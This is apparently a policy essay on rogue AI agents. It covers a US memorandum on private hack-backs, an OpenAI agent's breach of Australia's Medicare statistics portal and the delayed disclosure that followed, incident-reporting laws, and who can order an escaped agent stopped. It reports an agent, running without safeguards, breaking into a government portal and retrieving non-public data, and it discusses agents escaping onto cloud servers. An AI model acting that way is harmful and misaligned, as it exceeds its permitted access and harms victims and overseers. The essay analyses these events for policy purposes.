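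President Trump has authorised some private hacking without Congress. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a memorandum of 12 August, sets up a programme in which vetted companies may spy on or damage foreign criminal groups' systems. The companies work under contract to the Justice Department or the Department of Homeland Security, and need written approval for each operation. If a company hits a computer in the United States by mistake, it must stop and tell the government. The memorandum does not change the hacking laws, as KERA News' *Trump administration wants to allow companies to hack foreign cybercriminals* (2026) notes, so a victim that hacks back on its own still commits a crime.

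Five months before the White House authorized private companies to hack back, one of its cyber advisers had ruled out such a policy, saying "We're not interested in fighting pirates with pirates". Tom's Hardware's *White House authorizes private companies to launch 'hack-back' cyberattacks* also quotes a security executive who warns that foreign governments could treat the Americans involved as combatants when they travel.

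Private counterattacks could also harm innocent people and disrupt investigations, according to Bloomberg Government's *New Trump Cyber Strategy Prompts Companies to Mull Legal Limits*. The attackers may retaliate too. When the FBI and its partners disrupted a hacking group based in China, the group flooded them with traffic and stopped only when it realised it was attacking the FBI. Raghavan and colleagues observe that a private company would not have this protection.

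Federal approval should make harm to bystanders and clashes with investigators less likely. But it also makes companies much slower to act, and speed is one of the main reasons to let them strike back.

Neither the programme nor Lee's bill appears to cover rogue agents. The memorandum is about foreign groups that commit cybercrime, and the bill is about foreign individuals and entities. An American company's model that has escaped onto American cloud servers, with nobody directing it, fits neither description.

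### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved data that were not public. OpenAI had asked the agent, which was running without the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. The agent had already failed to get private data from another health agency. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records.

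Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament. The dates are in Australian time.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal. | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the breach internally by this date. | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public. | 83 |
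| 11 September | Staff see the email in a daily check. | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness. | 88 |
| About 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute. | 92 |

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also agreed that the breach might never have become known without OpenAI's email.

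OpenAI, the attacker's developer, had the first evidence of this breach. In an ordinary break-in, the victim has that evidence and the police look for the attacker, but here neither the victim nor the state knew there was anything to investigate. OpenAI itself found the breach only while reviewing its records after the Hugging Face intrusion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*.

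When a developer searches its own records, it pays for the search and suffers the embarrassment, while much of the benefit goes to the victims. The $1m security measure raises the same problem. OpenAI said in the autumn that its review was costing more than $500,000 a day, and by then it had informed more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents. A smaller developer, or one under less public pressure, might not have carried out such a review.

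The government was also slow. An email about a break-in sat for almost 36 hours in an inbox that staff checked once a day, and senior officials heard about it only a week later. Governments that expect such warnings need a contact point monitored at all hours, and developers need to know how to reach it.

OpenAI now says it will notify victims even before it fully understands an incident. It told the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

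### Duties to report and to allow checks

Some reporting laws apply to victims. A 2022 US law directs CISA to require critical infrastructure operators to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. But victims can report only what they notice, so a law meant to cover cases like the Medicare breach has to apply to developers.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. California's law covers loss of control only where it causes death or injury, so it would probably not have applied to the Medicare breach. New York's law is not yet in force. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they could currently decide whether to notify victims and would welcome a legal duty to do so, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator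 after OpenAI breach*.

Australia plans to introduce mandatory AI incident reporting in a bill in 2027. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced on 10 November that the government had accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the OpenAI Medicare breach, and said they included mandatory reporting. However, the recommendation is only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting with a deadline, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

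A reporting deadline that starts when a developer discovers an incident can shorten only the delay after discovery. If OpenAI had reported within 72 hours of 12 August, Services Australia would have known by day 57 instead of day 83, but the first 54 days would still have passed. A developer that never searches its records also has nothing to report, because it doesn't discover the incidents that would start the deadline.

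Independent checks could speed up discovery. Australia's planned regulator could penalise companies that refuse to let outsiders test their models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The law should require both these tests and searches of records of what a model's agents have already done, since testing the model does not cover those past actions. The review also suggested a crime of "failure to prevent" for companies that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models from causing harm. This would give developers a stronger reason to look for trouble early, but companies that report promptly should face lower penalties, as with civil liability.

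### Who can order a rogue agent stopped

Authority over a rogue agent depends mostly on where it is running. The table shows the position in the United States.

| Where the agent is running | Who can stop it |
|---|---|
| On its developer's machines | The developer |
| On a model that a company serves over the internet | The company, by cutting off access |
| On a rented cloud server | The cloud company under its contract with the customer, or a court |
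| On the computer of somebody who hasn't noticed it | The owner once warned, or the FBI with a warrant |
| On a computer abroad | The owner or authorities there, or the US government through a cyber operation |

No American official appears to have a specific legal power to order a rogue agent stopped in all these places at once. The Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close communications networks during a war or the threat of one, but nobody has tested whether an AI agent acting alone would count as such a threat. The European Commission can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, but this would not remove copies already running elsewhere.

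In the first hours, officials would probably have to rely on companies to cooperate. A cloud company that receives an urgent request to switch off a customer's servers may have to decide whether the request is genuine and whether the customer could sue. Governments could make this decision easier by agreeing in advance on how to verify such requests and protecting companies that comply in good faith.
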